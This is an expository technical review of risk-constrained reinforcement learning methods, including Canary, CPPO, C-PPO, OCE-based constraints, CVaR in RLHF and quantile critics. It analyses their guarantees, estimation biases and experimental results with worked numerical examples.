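Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit with the same $d$ and $\alpha$, and therefore the VaR limit, but the converse does not hold. If an accident has a cost of 100, $d=25$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the Cantelli constraint allows accidents in about 0.66% of episodes, the CVaR limit in 2.5% and the VaR limit in 10%.

If training lowers the cost of each accident but leaves the frequency at 10%, the Cantelli and CVaR limits give the same maximum cost per accident, 25, whereas the Gaussian formula allowed 39.9. In this example, Canary is therefore never too lax, but it can require accidents to be almost four times rarer than a CVaR limit would.

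Tangri and Calliess present Canary as a method for VaR limits, and by that standard it looks even more cautious, by a factor of about 15 in accident frequency. This caution is partly useful to someone who wants a CVaR limit, but a designer who chose VaR because it allows rare disasters of any size would get a different constraint from the one they asked for.

### Turning the variance into per-step costs

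Canary also has to predict the variance of policies that have not yet run. It adds the accumulated cost to the state,

$$y_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k,$$

along with the current discount weight $\gamma^t$. The squared cost return then splits into terms that each depend on a single step and this expanded state:

$$C^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\gamma^t c_t^2+2y_tc_t\right).$$

In the earlier example of a cost of 10 followed by a cost of 20, the first step now contributes 100 and the second contributes 800. Of that 800, 400 is the square of the second cost and 400 is twice its product with the earlier 10. TRC's recursion gives the same total, but it multiplies each cost by predicted future costs, while Canary multiplies it by the recorded past cost.

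Because $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ is now an expected sum of per-step terms, a standard critic can learn it, and the identity behind TRPO and CPO gives a surrogate with the correct gradient at the current policy. TRC's surrogate was missing part of that gradient.

One term still doesn't fit. Expanding the constraint gives

$$B(\pi)=\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\mathbb{E}[C^2]+2d\,\mu-\frac{\mu^2}{\alpha}-d^2\le 0,$$

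and the squared mean is the expected product of the costs of two independent episodes. No per-step cost within one episode adds up to that, even with the expanded state. Canary therefore takes CPO's surrogate for the mean and squares it.

The rest follows CPO closely, except that the update has two linearised cost constraints, one for $B$ and one for the mean. The algorithm solves this approximate problem exactly by checking the cases where neither cost constraint binds, only one does, or both do.

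### The guarantee for one update

Tangri and Calliess bound how far a single update can overshoot. Let $\epsilon_C$ be the largest expected cost advantage, as in CPO's bound, and let $\epsilon_2$ be the same quantity for the per-step terms of $C^2$. If the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraints, then

$$B(\pi')\le\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\epsilon_2+2d\,\epsilon_C+\frac{2\epsilon_C}{\alpha}\left(\mu+\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\right)\right],$$

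where $\mu$ is the old policy's mean cost. The new policy's mean obeys the same bound as in CPO.

$B$ is in units of squared cost, so an overshoot does not translate directly into a violation probability. If the mean is still below the limit, an overshoot of $\sigma^2/(2\alpha)$ doubles the upper bound on the violation probability from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$. At an overshoot of $(1/\alpha-1)\sigma^2$, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

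The theorem's guarantee can become empty within a single update. The accident-prone policy just meets a limit of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$, and with its standard deviation of 30, the guarantee is empty once the overshoot reaches 8,100. If an update starts from this policy with $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and an $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.1, the theorem allows an overshoot of about 84,000, even without the $\epsilon_2$ term.

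As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, and it grows faster than CPO's because of the extra $1/(1-\gamma)$ inside the brackets. The reported experiments used a cost discount of exactly 1, where the formula gives no finite bound. For those runs, the theorem is better read as a reason to expect small steps to be safe than as a guarantee.

Like CPO's bound, it also assumes exact moments and advantages, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. Noise in the estimated mean makes the estimate of $B$ too low on average, because squaring a noisy estimate tends to give too large a number and the squared mean enters $B$ with a minus sign. The average shortfall is $\sigma^2/(\alpha N)$ for a batch of $N$ episodes, or $2.5\sigma^2$ with 20 episodes and $\alpha=0.02$. The constraint multiplies $\sigma^2$ by 49, so on average the algorithm enforces a margin of about 6.8 standard deviations instead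 of 7, a small error on the unsafe side.

### When the constraint is out of reach

Early in training, a policy is often far over the limit, and the Cantelli constraint on its own can then be harmful. When the mean is above $d$, raising it further makes $(d-\mu)^2$ larger and $B$ smaller, so an update meant to reduce $B$ may increase the cost. To avoid this, a version of the paper dated June 2026 switched to an ordinary CPO update on the mean whenever the mean was at or above the limit.

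The September version replaces that switch with a three-tier rule. Before each update, Canary calculates the lowest mean cost and the lowest $B$ that the linear approximations allow within the trust region.

- If the trust region contains a policy that satisfies both constraints, Canary maximises reward subject to both.
- If it can bring the mean under the limit but can't satisfy the Cantelli constraint, it ignores reward and reduces $B$ as far as possible while keeping the mean under the limit.
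- If it can't bring the mean under the limit either, it only reduces the mean.

Cantelli's inequality also explains why the mean comes first. Applied to the lower tail, it shows that a policy whose mean is more than $\sigma/\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$ above the limit violates the limit with probability greater than $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, that distance is a third of a standard deviation. Such a policy cannot comply unless its mean or variance changes, whatever the shape of its distribution.

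### What the caution costs

Tangri and Calliess measured the conservatism on IcyLake, a small grid world where the agent chooses between snow and ice. In the January version of the task, a snow tile always incurred a cost of 2, while an ice tile incurred 0.5 plus a 10% chance of a slip that added 10. Ice therefore had a lower mean cost, 1.5, but a standard deviation of 3. Across the permitted violation probabilities they tested, Canary's violation rate settled at between a quarter and half of the permitted value. The agent could have taken more risk for more reward and stayed within the limit.

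Tangri and Calliess trained 30 policies with different random seeds on each of two robot tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, all with the 2% target. None of the policies met the Cantelli constraint by the end of training, but the violation probability was usually below the target.

Both can be true because the constraint is sufficient for meeting the target but not necessary. At $\alpha=0.02$ it requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the trained policies reached 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances Cantelli's inequality only guarantees violation probabilities below 2.6% and 3.8%, both of which exceed the 2% target. The actual rates, which follow from the comparison with Gaussian tails in the previous section, were about 0.1% and 0.9%. These tails are heavy, but they are still far from the worst case that Cantelli's inequality allows.

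So Cantelli's inequality does not guarantee the low violation rates observed on these two tasks. The CVaR is even less certain, because a violation rate below 2% shows only that the VaR limit is met.

The constraint may be impossible to satisfy on some tasks. Since costs are non-negative, a policy that satisfies it must have a cost standard deviation of at most $d/\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$, even if its mean cost is close to zero. This maximum is 21.4 for EcoAnt, which has a limit of 150, and 14.3 for PointGoal, which has a limit of 100. If the environment's randomness alone produces a larger standard deviation, no policy can satisfy the constraint. That could explain the unmet constraints, but so could stopping training too early.

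An unreachable constraint also reduces reward, because the three-tier rule leaves reward out of any update where the linear approximations put the Cantelli constraint outside the trust region. This happens even if the violation probability is already well below the target, since the algorithm never uses that probability.

### From the January version to the September version

Tangri and Calliess first posted the work in January 2026 as *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, with stronger claims for the method. They trained EcoAnt policies with five random seeds, a 500-unit battery and a 10% limit on the probability of running out. The algorithm recorded no violations, and they concluded that it could explore safely "without any failure experience in feasible settings". They argued that because it learns from the mean and variance of energy use, which can be observed in every episode,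 it can back away from the limit before the battery runs out.

The later EcoAnt experiment is a harder test, with a 2% target and six times as many seeds, and about one episode in a thousand exceeded the limit. Because the settings differ, this does not refute the January result, but it shows that the method does not always prevent violations. The September version also reports the unmet Cantelli constraints, which matters because the theoretical case for safety in both versions depends on satisfying them.

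It is also more explicit about which tasks suit the method. Its analysis of noise in the constraint estimates finds an advantage over direct CVaR estimates only if costs are dense, meaning that the share of episodes with any cost is larger than $\alpha$. Sparse costs are a problem for the accident-prone policy, which must reduce accidents to about 0.66% of episodes to satisfy the Cantelli constraint at a limit of 25 and $\alpha=0.1$. At that rate, about 88% of batches of 20 episodes contain no accident, so their measured mean and variance are both zero. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution shape, but a bound computed from those batches does not reflect the risk of an accident.

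## How does PPO train with an auxiliary threshold?

TRC and Canary summarise the cost distribution by its mean and variance. Most CVaR methods built on PPO instead work with the tail directly, using a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev devised for investment portfolios. The formula adds one variable, the auxiliary threshold $\eta$, to turn CVaR into an average over episodes, which PPO can estimate from a batch.

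### The formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\eta)^+\right]\right\}$$

Here $(x)^+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so only episodes that cost more than $\eta$ contribute to the expectation.

If we raise $\eta$ by a small amount, the first term rises by that amount, and the second falls by the same amount times $\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)/\alpha$, because each episode above the threshold now exceeds it by less. Raising $\eta$ therefore lowers the total when more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have costs above $\eta$, and raises it when fewer do. The total is smallest when exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes lie above $\eta$, which makes $\eta$ the VaR. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed the VaR, so the sum is their average cost.

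The best threshold can jump as $\alpha$ changes, as it does for the accident-prone policy, which costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest. For $\eta$ between 0 and 100, the expression in braces equals $50+0.5\eta$ at $\alpha=0.2$, so the best threshold is 0 and the CVaR is 50. At $\alpha=0.05$ it equals $200-\eta$, so the best threshold is 100 and the CVaR is 100. At $\alpha=0.1$ it equals 100 for every $\eta$ in that range, so all these thresholds are equally good, and the VaR of 0 is the smallest of them.

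The formula is convex in $\eta$, but it isn't differentiable where $\eta$ equals a cost that many episodes share. In the example at $\alpha=0.2$, the slope jumps from $-4$ to $0.5$ at $\eta=0$. The problem is also not convex in the parameters of a neural network policy. *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) describes the formula as convex and differentiable.

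The formula implies that the CVaR is at most $d$ exactly when some $\eta$ makes the expression in braces at most $d$. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) uses this equivalence for its constraint. Training can therefore adjust $\eta$ and the policy together, and a poor choice of $\eta$ can't make an unsafe policy appear to satisfy the constraint, provided that the expectation is exact.

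The formula does not break the tail into per-step costs, so an ordinary critic still can't learn it from the current state alone. The simplest fix is to give each finished episode a single score.

### Fixed and refitted thresholds

With a batch of episodes, the expectation is no longer exact, and the direction of the error depends on how the algorithm chooses $\eta$.

If $\eta$ is fixed before the batch is collected, the batch average is an unbiased estimate of the expression in braces at that $\eta$. The CVaR is the minimum of that expression over $\eta$, so the estimate is either correct or too high on average. If the algorithm instead picks the $\eta$ that minimises the batch average, the result is never higher than the batch average at the true best threshold. That average is an unbiased estimate of the CVaR, so the refitted estimate is either correct or too low on average.

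The averages below are for batches of 20 episodes at $\alpha=0.1$. The first policy is the accident-prone one. The second has accidents in 2.5% of episodes, which just meets a CVaR limit of 25.

| Threshold | Accidents in 10% of episodes (true CVaR 100) | Accidents in 2.5% (true CVaR 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Fixed at 50 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Fixed at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refitted to each batch | 74 | 24 |

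Refitting the threshold to each batch gives the same result as the direct estimate from the first section, which sorts the batch and averages the two worst episodes. The estimate is too low on average, because batches with fewer than two accidents lower it and a third accident in another batch can't raise it above 100 to compensate. The bias is much smaller for the safer policy, because its batches rarely contain more than two accidents.

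A fixed threshold of 0 gives estimates that are right on average for both policies but noisy. For the accident-prone policy, each accident in the batch adds 50 to the estimate, and the standard deviation is 67, compared with 35 for the refitted version. A threshold of 100 removes the noise because the estimate is then 100 whatever the accident rate. For the second policy, that estimate would be four times the limit. A threshold of 100 also gives training no direction, since no episode has a cost above 100 and every tail weight is therefore zero.

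These errors are smaller when costs vary smoothly. Suppose costs are uniform between 0 and 100. At $\alpha=0.1$, the VaR is then 90 and the CVaR is 95. A threshold that is 5 units too high or too low raises the expression by 1.25, and an error of 2 units raises it by 0.2. The refitted estimate from 20 episodes averages 92.9, about 2 below the true CVaR.

Tangri and Calliess show that, if batches are large and the cost has zero probability of exactly equaling the VaR, an error in the fitted threshold affects the CVaR estimate only at second order. Refitting the threshold therefore adds almost nothing to the sampling noise. That noise is still large because only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ episodes are useful. Costs that count rare accidents can violate the zero-probability condition, as they do in the running example.

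Many training algorithms move $\eta$ a small step after each batch instead of fixing or refitting it. Because $\eta$ then depends mostly on earlier batches, the error in the CVaR estimate is more like the error from a fixed threshold. The estimate tends to be too high, especially when the policy has just improved and the threshold has not yet adjusted.

### CPPO's updates

CVaR proximal policy optimisation (CPPO), which Ying and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2021 and published in full in 2022, combines this formula with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. It constrains the low tail of reward and has no separate cost. Writing $R$ for the discounted reward of an episode and $b$ for the lowest acceptable average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, it solves

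$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta-R)^+\right]\right\}\ge b,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network. A robot that enters a hazard without losing reward doesn't violate this constraint, however often it does so.

Ying and colleagues want policies that keep working when the environment changes. They prove that if the transition probabilities shift, the expected reward changes by at most a multiple of the gap between the values of the best and worst states. Raising the worst state's value would narrow the gap, but they consider that value too pessimistic a target and hard to estimate. They therefore use the average value over the worst starting states instead, and then replace that average with the CVaR of whole-episode reward, which is never higher than the average.

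Each replacement makes the problem easier, but the theorem then applies less directly. Even if the average value over bad starting states is high, a state later in the episode can still have a very low value.

The Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda)=-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\left(\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta-R)^+\right]-\eta+b\right).$$

CPPO lowers $L$ by changing $\theta$ and $\eta$, and raises it by changing $\lambda$. After a batch of $N$ episodes with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, the threshold and multiplier updates are

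$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\ell_\eta\,\lambda\left(\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\mathbf 1\{R_i\le\eta\}-1\right),$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\ell_\lambda\left(\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i(\eta-R_i)^+-\eta+b\right),$$

where $\ell_\eta$ and $\ell_\lambda$ are step sizes and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch falls at or below the threshold, $\eta$ goes down, and if less does, it goes up. The size of the step is proportional to $\lambda$, so the threshold stops moving whenever the multiplier is zero. If the constraint becomes active again later, $\eta$ may still reflect an older policy. The multiplier should never be negative, although the printed update does not enforce this.

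For the policy, the derived gradient says to move $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi)\left(R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\eta-R)^+\right)\right],$$

where $P_\theta(\xi)$ is the probability of the whole episode $\xi$. An episode below the threshold is scored as if its reward had been lower. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=500$, for example, an episode with a reward of 400 counts as $-100$.

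### Where PPO's machinery stops

CPPO uses PPO's clipped objective and advantage estimates only for the reward term, and keeps the whole-episode form above for the tail term. Since $\log P_\theta(\xi)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions, plus terms that do not depend on the policy, every action in a bad episode receives the same weight. If a simulated robot walks well for 900 steps and then stumbles, the update discourages all 900 steps as strongly as the stumble. The good actions also appear in episodes that end well, so their probabilities recover over many episodes, but the noise in each batch is large.

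The tail term also has no clip. If an implementation makes several passes over a batch, as PPO usually does, the clip limits the reward term, but the tail term keeps lowering the probability of every action in the bad episodes.

The published pseudocode also scales the two terms differently, averaging the reward term over episodes and time steps but the tail term only over episodes. With 1,000-step episodes and the same $\lambda$, this makes the tail term 1,000 times larger relative to the reward term than in the derived gradient. The multiplier can compensate by settling at a smaller value, but a step size chosen for the derived version would be far too large.

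The same pseudocode has sign errors. It updates the policy by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\ell_\theta\left[\frac1N\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_i)\,\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\eta-R_i)^+ +\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\,g(\epsilon,\hat A_{i,t})\right)\right],$$

where $T$ is the episode length, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio and $g$ is the clipped version of the advantage term. The tail term has the correct sign, because subtracting it makes bad episodes less likely. But the minus sign in front of the bracket also applies to the clipped reward term, which PPO is supposed to increase. Followed literally, this update makes actions with positive advantage less likely. The reward term should have a minus sign inside the bracket, as the derived gradient does.

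The critic's update has the same problem. It should reduce the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the observed returns, but the printed step increases that difference. These are probably errors in the write-up rather than the code, since the trained policies earned high rewards, but anyone reimplementing CPPO should start from the derivation.

### A limit that moves

CPPO resets its bound $b$ every epoch to the average reward of the worst $K$ of the previous epoch's $N$ episodes. Ying and colleagues argue that a constant $b$ makes little sense while the policy is still improving. They choose $K/N$ larger than $\alpha$, so the worst tenth of new episodes, for instance, might have to do as well on average as the worst fifth of the previous ones.

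Suppose a policy's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1,000. Its worst tenth average 50 and its worst fifth average 100. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $K/N=0.2$, the new limit is 100, so the policy violates it unless the average of its worst tenth rises from 50 to 100. If training goes badly and rewards become uniform between 0 and 500, the limit falls to 50 in the next epoch. The constraint therefore keeps pushing the policy to raise its low tail. Because the limit changes with the policy, a designer can't choose a minimum in advance and check the finished policy against it.

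Ying and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward of the best constrained policy, but it is weak when the tail fraction $\alpha$ is small. If no episode can earn more than 100 and the best unconstrained policy averages 95, the bound at $\alpha=0.1$ guarantees an average of 50. If the unconstrained policy averages 90, the bound guarantees 0.

### What the MuJoCo tests measured

Ying and colleagues tested CPPO on five locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, training 10 policies per task, each with a different random seed. The table gives the mean reward per episode and the standard deviation across the 10 policies.

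| Task | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO had the higher mean on all five tasks, which Ying and colleagues attribute to penalising low-reward episodes. The evidence is strong only for Swimmer, where the difference is about four standard errors, compared with at most 1.5 on the other tasks. The smaller spread on Hopper suggests that training is more consistent across seeds, but it doesn't measure how much one policy's reward varies between episodes, which is what the constraint concerns.

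The CPPO experiments also included a neural network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 algorithm, which uses the same threshold formula without PPO. Its scores ranged from 7 on Ant to 1,039 on Hopper, close to those of a plain policy gradient method with no risk constraint. CPPO's large lead over it therefore probably comes mostly from PPO.

To test robustness, Ying and colleagues changed the robot's mass on four of the tasks and separately added Gaussian or adversarial noise to its observations. CPPO kept a higher average reward than the other methods, especially on Swimmer and Hopper. It already had part of this advantage on those two tasks before the disturbances were added. The main results report averages but not CVaR, so they don't show whether the CVaR constraint improved the worst returns.

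### Repairing the tail term

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) retested CPPO on a simulated four-legged robot at $\alpha=0.25$, with 10 training runs. They found it unstable and slower to converge than their modified version. Even the modified version learned more slowly than PPO at first and only reached comparable reward by the end, so the reward advantage seen in 2022 did not carry over to this task.

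Their version puts the correct minus sign on the reward term, keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum, and changes the tail term in two ways. The first change is to estimate an episode's reward before it ends, by adding the critic's prediction to the reward collected so far:

$$\tilde R=\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T V(s_T).$$

This suits their setup, which runs 2,048 simulated robots in parallel and would waste time waiting for every episode to finish. But the critic predicts an average, so the tail doesn't reflect risk that appears only after the cut-off. If a tenth of otherwise identical episodes will fail later, a perfect critic assigns them all the same average loss at the cut-off.

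The second change is to clip the tail term, which Zeng and Dixit say should prevent extreme returns from producing unbounded penalty gradients. For an episode with shortfall $x=(\eta-\tilde R)^+$, the loss contains $\min(\rho x,(1+\delta)x)$, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $\delta$ is a clipping parameter. PPO uses a minimum because its objective is maximised, but this term is minimised. As printed, the term keeps decreasing as $\rho$ falls to zero. It becomes constant only when $\rho$ exceeds $1+\delta$, which is when an action from a bad episode has become more likely and the penalty is most needed. A restraint like PPO's would take the larger of $\rho x$ and the same term with $\rho$ clipped.

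The probability ratio itself restrains updates somewhat, because its gradient is $\rho$ times the gradient of the log-probability. The push against an action therefore weakens as the action becomes less likely, whereas in CPPO it stays equally strong. The experiments changed both the clipping and the return estimate, so they do not show which change made training more stable.

Zeng and Dixit still update the limit after each iteration, setting it to 30% of the current VaR plus 70% of the previous limit. In the low tail of reward, the CVaR can't be higher than the VaR, so this keeps the constraint active. For example, if rewards stayed uniform between 0 and 1,000, the limit would settle at 250 while the CVaR remained at 125. The policy can fully satisfy such a constraint only if all its worst episodes earn the same reward.

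Zeng and Dixit report tail results for policies trained with five values of $\alpha$ and tested in eight altered simulations. With drifting noise in the velocity readings or delayed joint commands, the policy trained at $\alpha=0.05$ achieved nearly twice PPO's mean reward and CVaR. PPO did best on a 20-degree slope and with randomised motor gains. On a physical robot climbing a ramp, success rates were 70% at $\alpha=0.25$, 55% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 30% for PPO, with 15 trials each. These results are reasonable evidence that penalising the low tail can make a policy more robust, although the best $\alpha$ depends on the disturbance.

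### Switching between reward and cost

*Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the threshold without a Lagrange multiplier. Its algorithm, C-PPO, decides which joint angles of a robotic arm to transmit so that a digital copy can follow the arm's movements. The aim is to send as few packets as possible while keeping the copy's long-term error under a fixed limit.

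Before each policy update, C-PPO takes 500 gradient steps on the threshold and uses the result to estimate the CVaR. If the estimate is within the limit, C-PPO takes a PPO step to raise reward; otherwise, it takes one to reduce cost. Frequent threshold updates reduce the lag that can affect CPPO, but they bring the estimate closer to a refitted one, which tends to be too low.

Even 500 steps may not be enough for the threshold to follow a sudden fall in cost. With the published step size of 0.002 and a tail fraction of 0.05, 500 steps can lower the threshold by at most 1, because the slope of the formula never exceeds 1. They can raise it by up to 19, because the slope can reach $-19$ when costs lie above the threshold.

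C-PPO's limit stays fixed during training, unlike CPPO's, but it applies to a different quantity. Meng and colleagues take the CVaR over the critic's predictions for the states and actions the policy visits, not over the costs of complete episodes. If the accident-prone policy always starts from the same state and accidents happen purely by chance, an accurate critic predicts a cost of 10 at the start of every episode. The CVaR of those predictions is therefore 10, although the worst tenth of episodes cost 100. Predictions made later in an episode could reveal some accidents in advance, but the critic still averages over the randomness to come.

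The cost-reduction step also doesn't target the tail, because it uses the ordinary advantage for mean cost. Suppose ordinary episodes cost 5 and accidents, which occur in a tenth of episodes, cost 100. Saving 2 in every episode and preventing a fifth of the accidents both lower the mean by about 2. The first lowers the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ from 100 to 98, while the second lowers it to 81. C-PPO doesn't favor the second, because it uses its CVaR estimate only to determine when to reduce cost.

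In the experiments, C-PPO cut the packet rate by 83% from its starting level while the estimated CVaR fluctuated around the limit. Replacing CVaR with the mean in the constraint gave an average error of 0.041, compared with 0.032 for C-PPO. The long-term cost stayed below its threshold of 25 with probability 98.5%, above the 95% implied by the confidence level. This meets the corresponding VaR limit but doesn't show how large the cost was in the other 1.5% of cases.

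### A fixed limit with ordinary critics

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, impose a fixed CVaR limit and avoid whole-episode scores altogether. They apply the threshold formula to a per-step quantity $v(s,a)$, such as the robot's velocity, across all the steps the policy takes. For a fixed threshold, each step has its own penalty,

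$$\eta+\frac1\alpha\,(v(s_t,a_t)-\eta)^+ .$$

The discounted sum of these penalties is an ordinary expected return, so a standard critic can learn it and PPO needs no changes. However, the limit covers, for instance, the worst tenth of time steps rather than the worst tenth of episodes.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed threshold, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, which is a standard condition. The result extends to the best threshold if the condition holds for thresholds around it. They note that earlier work with whole-episode CVaR constraints, including Chow and colleagues', did not establish such a relation.

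The method can be slow because every update of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ requires an approximately optimal policy. When gradients are noisy, Lee and colleagues' convergence bound grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance could take 256 times as many updates. This is a worst-case bound, but they acknowledge long training times and a need to tune the step sizes.

The experiments used four navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark and a simple simulated robot with random noise added to its actions. The results are averages over the last 10 episodes.

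| Task | PPO cost | Constrained cost | PPO reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constraint clearly changed the robot's behaviour. On Button it also cut the reward by almost 90%, while on Push the constrained robot earned more than the unconstrained one. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the tail of the distribution, because even the accident-prone policy would complete 10 episodes without an accident 35% of the time.

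In separate tests that limited velocity, Lee and colleagues set out to verify that the threshold converges to the CVaR. It settled instead at the upper quantile of the robot's velocities, as the formula implies.

### The tail as an objective

Several recent methods use CVaR in training without setting a limit on it. *ClauseLens* (2025) describes its PPO variant for pricing reinsurance as CVaR-constrained, but it computes the policy gradient from only the lowest-reward episodes. Its multipliers enforce statutory and institutional rules, not a CVaR limit. It therefore tries to make reward in the worst episodes as high as possible, without setting a minimum acceptable level.

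Some methods for training language models use CVaR in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes responses and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the threshold formula to optimise the lower tail of these scores. It builds on risk-averse RLHF, a 2024 method that maximises the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. Neither method imposes a separate limit on harm.

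Safe RLHF trains a cost model to score harmfulness and, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the cost below a threshold. The threshold applies to the mean cost, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later variant, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the mean with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

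*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a tail constraint for language models, but it uses no auxiliary threshold. It requires first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model must not exceed any cost level more often than a reference model does. In training, they pursue this through a regularised measure of the distance between the two models' cost distributions.

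If the requirement holds exactly, the new model's CVaR is no higher than the reference model's at any $\alpha$. Chittepu and colleagues can also weight parts of the distribution to focus on the tail. But the limit is relative to the reference model. If the reference model's CVaR is 100, the new model's may also be 100, even if the designer can tolerate only 25.

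## Can a learned cost distribution estimate the tail?

A distributional cost critic predicts the distribution of future cost from each state, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. It doesn't have to assume a Gaussian, as TRC does, or rely on a worst case, as Canary does. It can also learn at every time step, whereas CPPO scores whole episodes. If the critic is accurate, the CVaR can be computed directly from its output. But a CVaR limit depends on the tail, where data are scarcest, and the critic estimates much of the tail from its own earlier predictions.

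### How a quantile critic learns

*Policy Gradient Methods for Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (2024) contrasts two common critic designs. A categorical critic learns the probability of each cost on a fixed grid, while a quantile critic learns the costs at fixed probabilities.

For each state and action, a quantile critic outputs $M$ numbers $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, called atoms. Each atom stands for a share $1/M$ of the possible outcomes, and atom $m$ should settle at the quantile in the middle of its share, at level $\tau_m=(2m-1)/(2M)$. With 25 atoms, the levels are 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98. The critic learns them by minimising the quantile regression loss

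$$\rho_\tau(x)=x\left(\tau-\mathbf 1\{x<0\}\right),$$

where $x$ is a target cost minus the atom.

A target one unit above the top atom adds 0.98 to the loss and a target one unit below adds 0.02, so each target above pushes the atom up 49 times as hard as each target below pushes it down. The pushes balance at the 0.98 quantile, where the 2% of targets above the atom supply half of the total push. A batch of 20 episodes has a 67% chance of containing none above the true 0.98 quantile, and in such a batch every completed episode pushes the top atom down.

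The targets need not come from completed episodes. After one step, the critic can use its own predictions for the next state:

$$c_t+\gamma\,\theta_j(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad j=1,\dots,M.$$

The distributional Bellman target adds the step's cost to each discounted atom for the next state. If the step costs 10 and the next state's atoms are 0, 0, 0 and 100, then without discounting the targets are 10, 10, 10 and 110. Using predictions as training targets, called bootstrapping, lets the critic combine what it has learned from many episodes that pass through similar states, so one accident can inform its predictions for other episodes.

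### Reading CVaR off the atoms

The CVaR is the average of the top $\alpha M$ atoms. With 25 atoms and $\alpha=0.1$ that is 2.5 atoms, so the exact share takes the top two and half of the next:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\approx\frac{\theta_{25}+\theta_{24}+\tfrac12\theta_{23}}{2.5}.$$

Rounding to two or three atoms would average the worst 8% or 12% instead. The table below assumes that training has placed every atom exactly at its quantile.

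| Cost return | Atoms at 0.90, 0.94, 0.98 | Estimate from atoms | Gaussian formula | True CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 90, 94, 98 | 94.8 | 100.7 | 95 |
| Exponential with mean 10 | 23.0, 28.1, 39.1 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
| 100 in 5% of episodes, else 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 40 | 43.2 | 50 |
| 100 in 2.5% of episodes, else 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 40 | 29.9 | 25 |
| 100 in 1.9% of episodes, else 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25.9 | 19 |

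The atoms are clearly better than the Gaussian formula for smooth distributions, but not for rare accidents, where 25 atoms are too coarse. The estimate stays at 40 as the accident rate falls from 6% to 2%, then drops to 0, and would do so even if each accident had a cost of 10,000. A trained network blurs these jumps, but it can't reliably represent outcomes that fall between its atoms.

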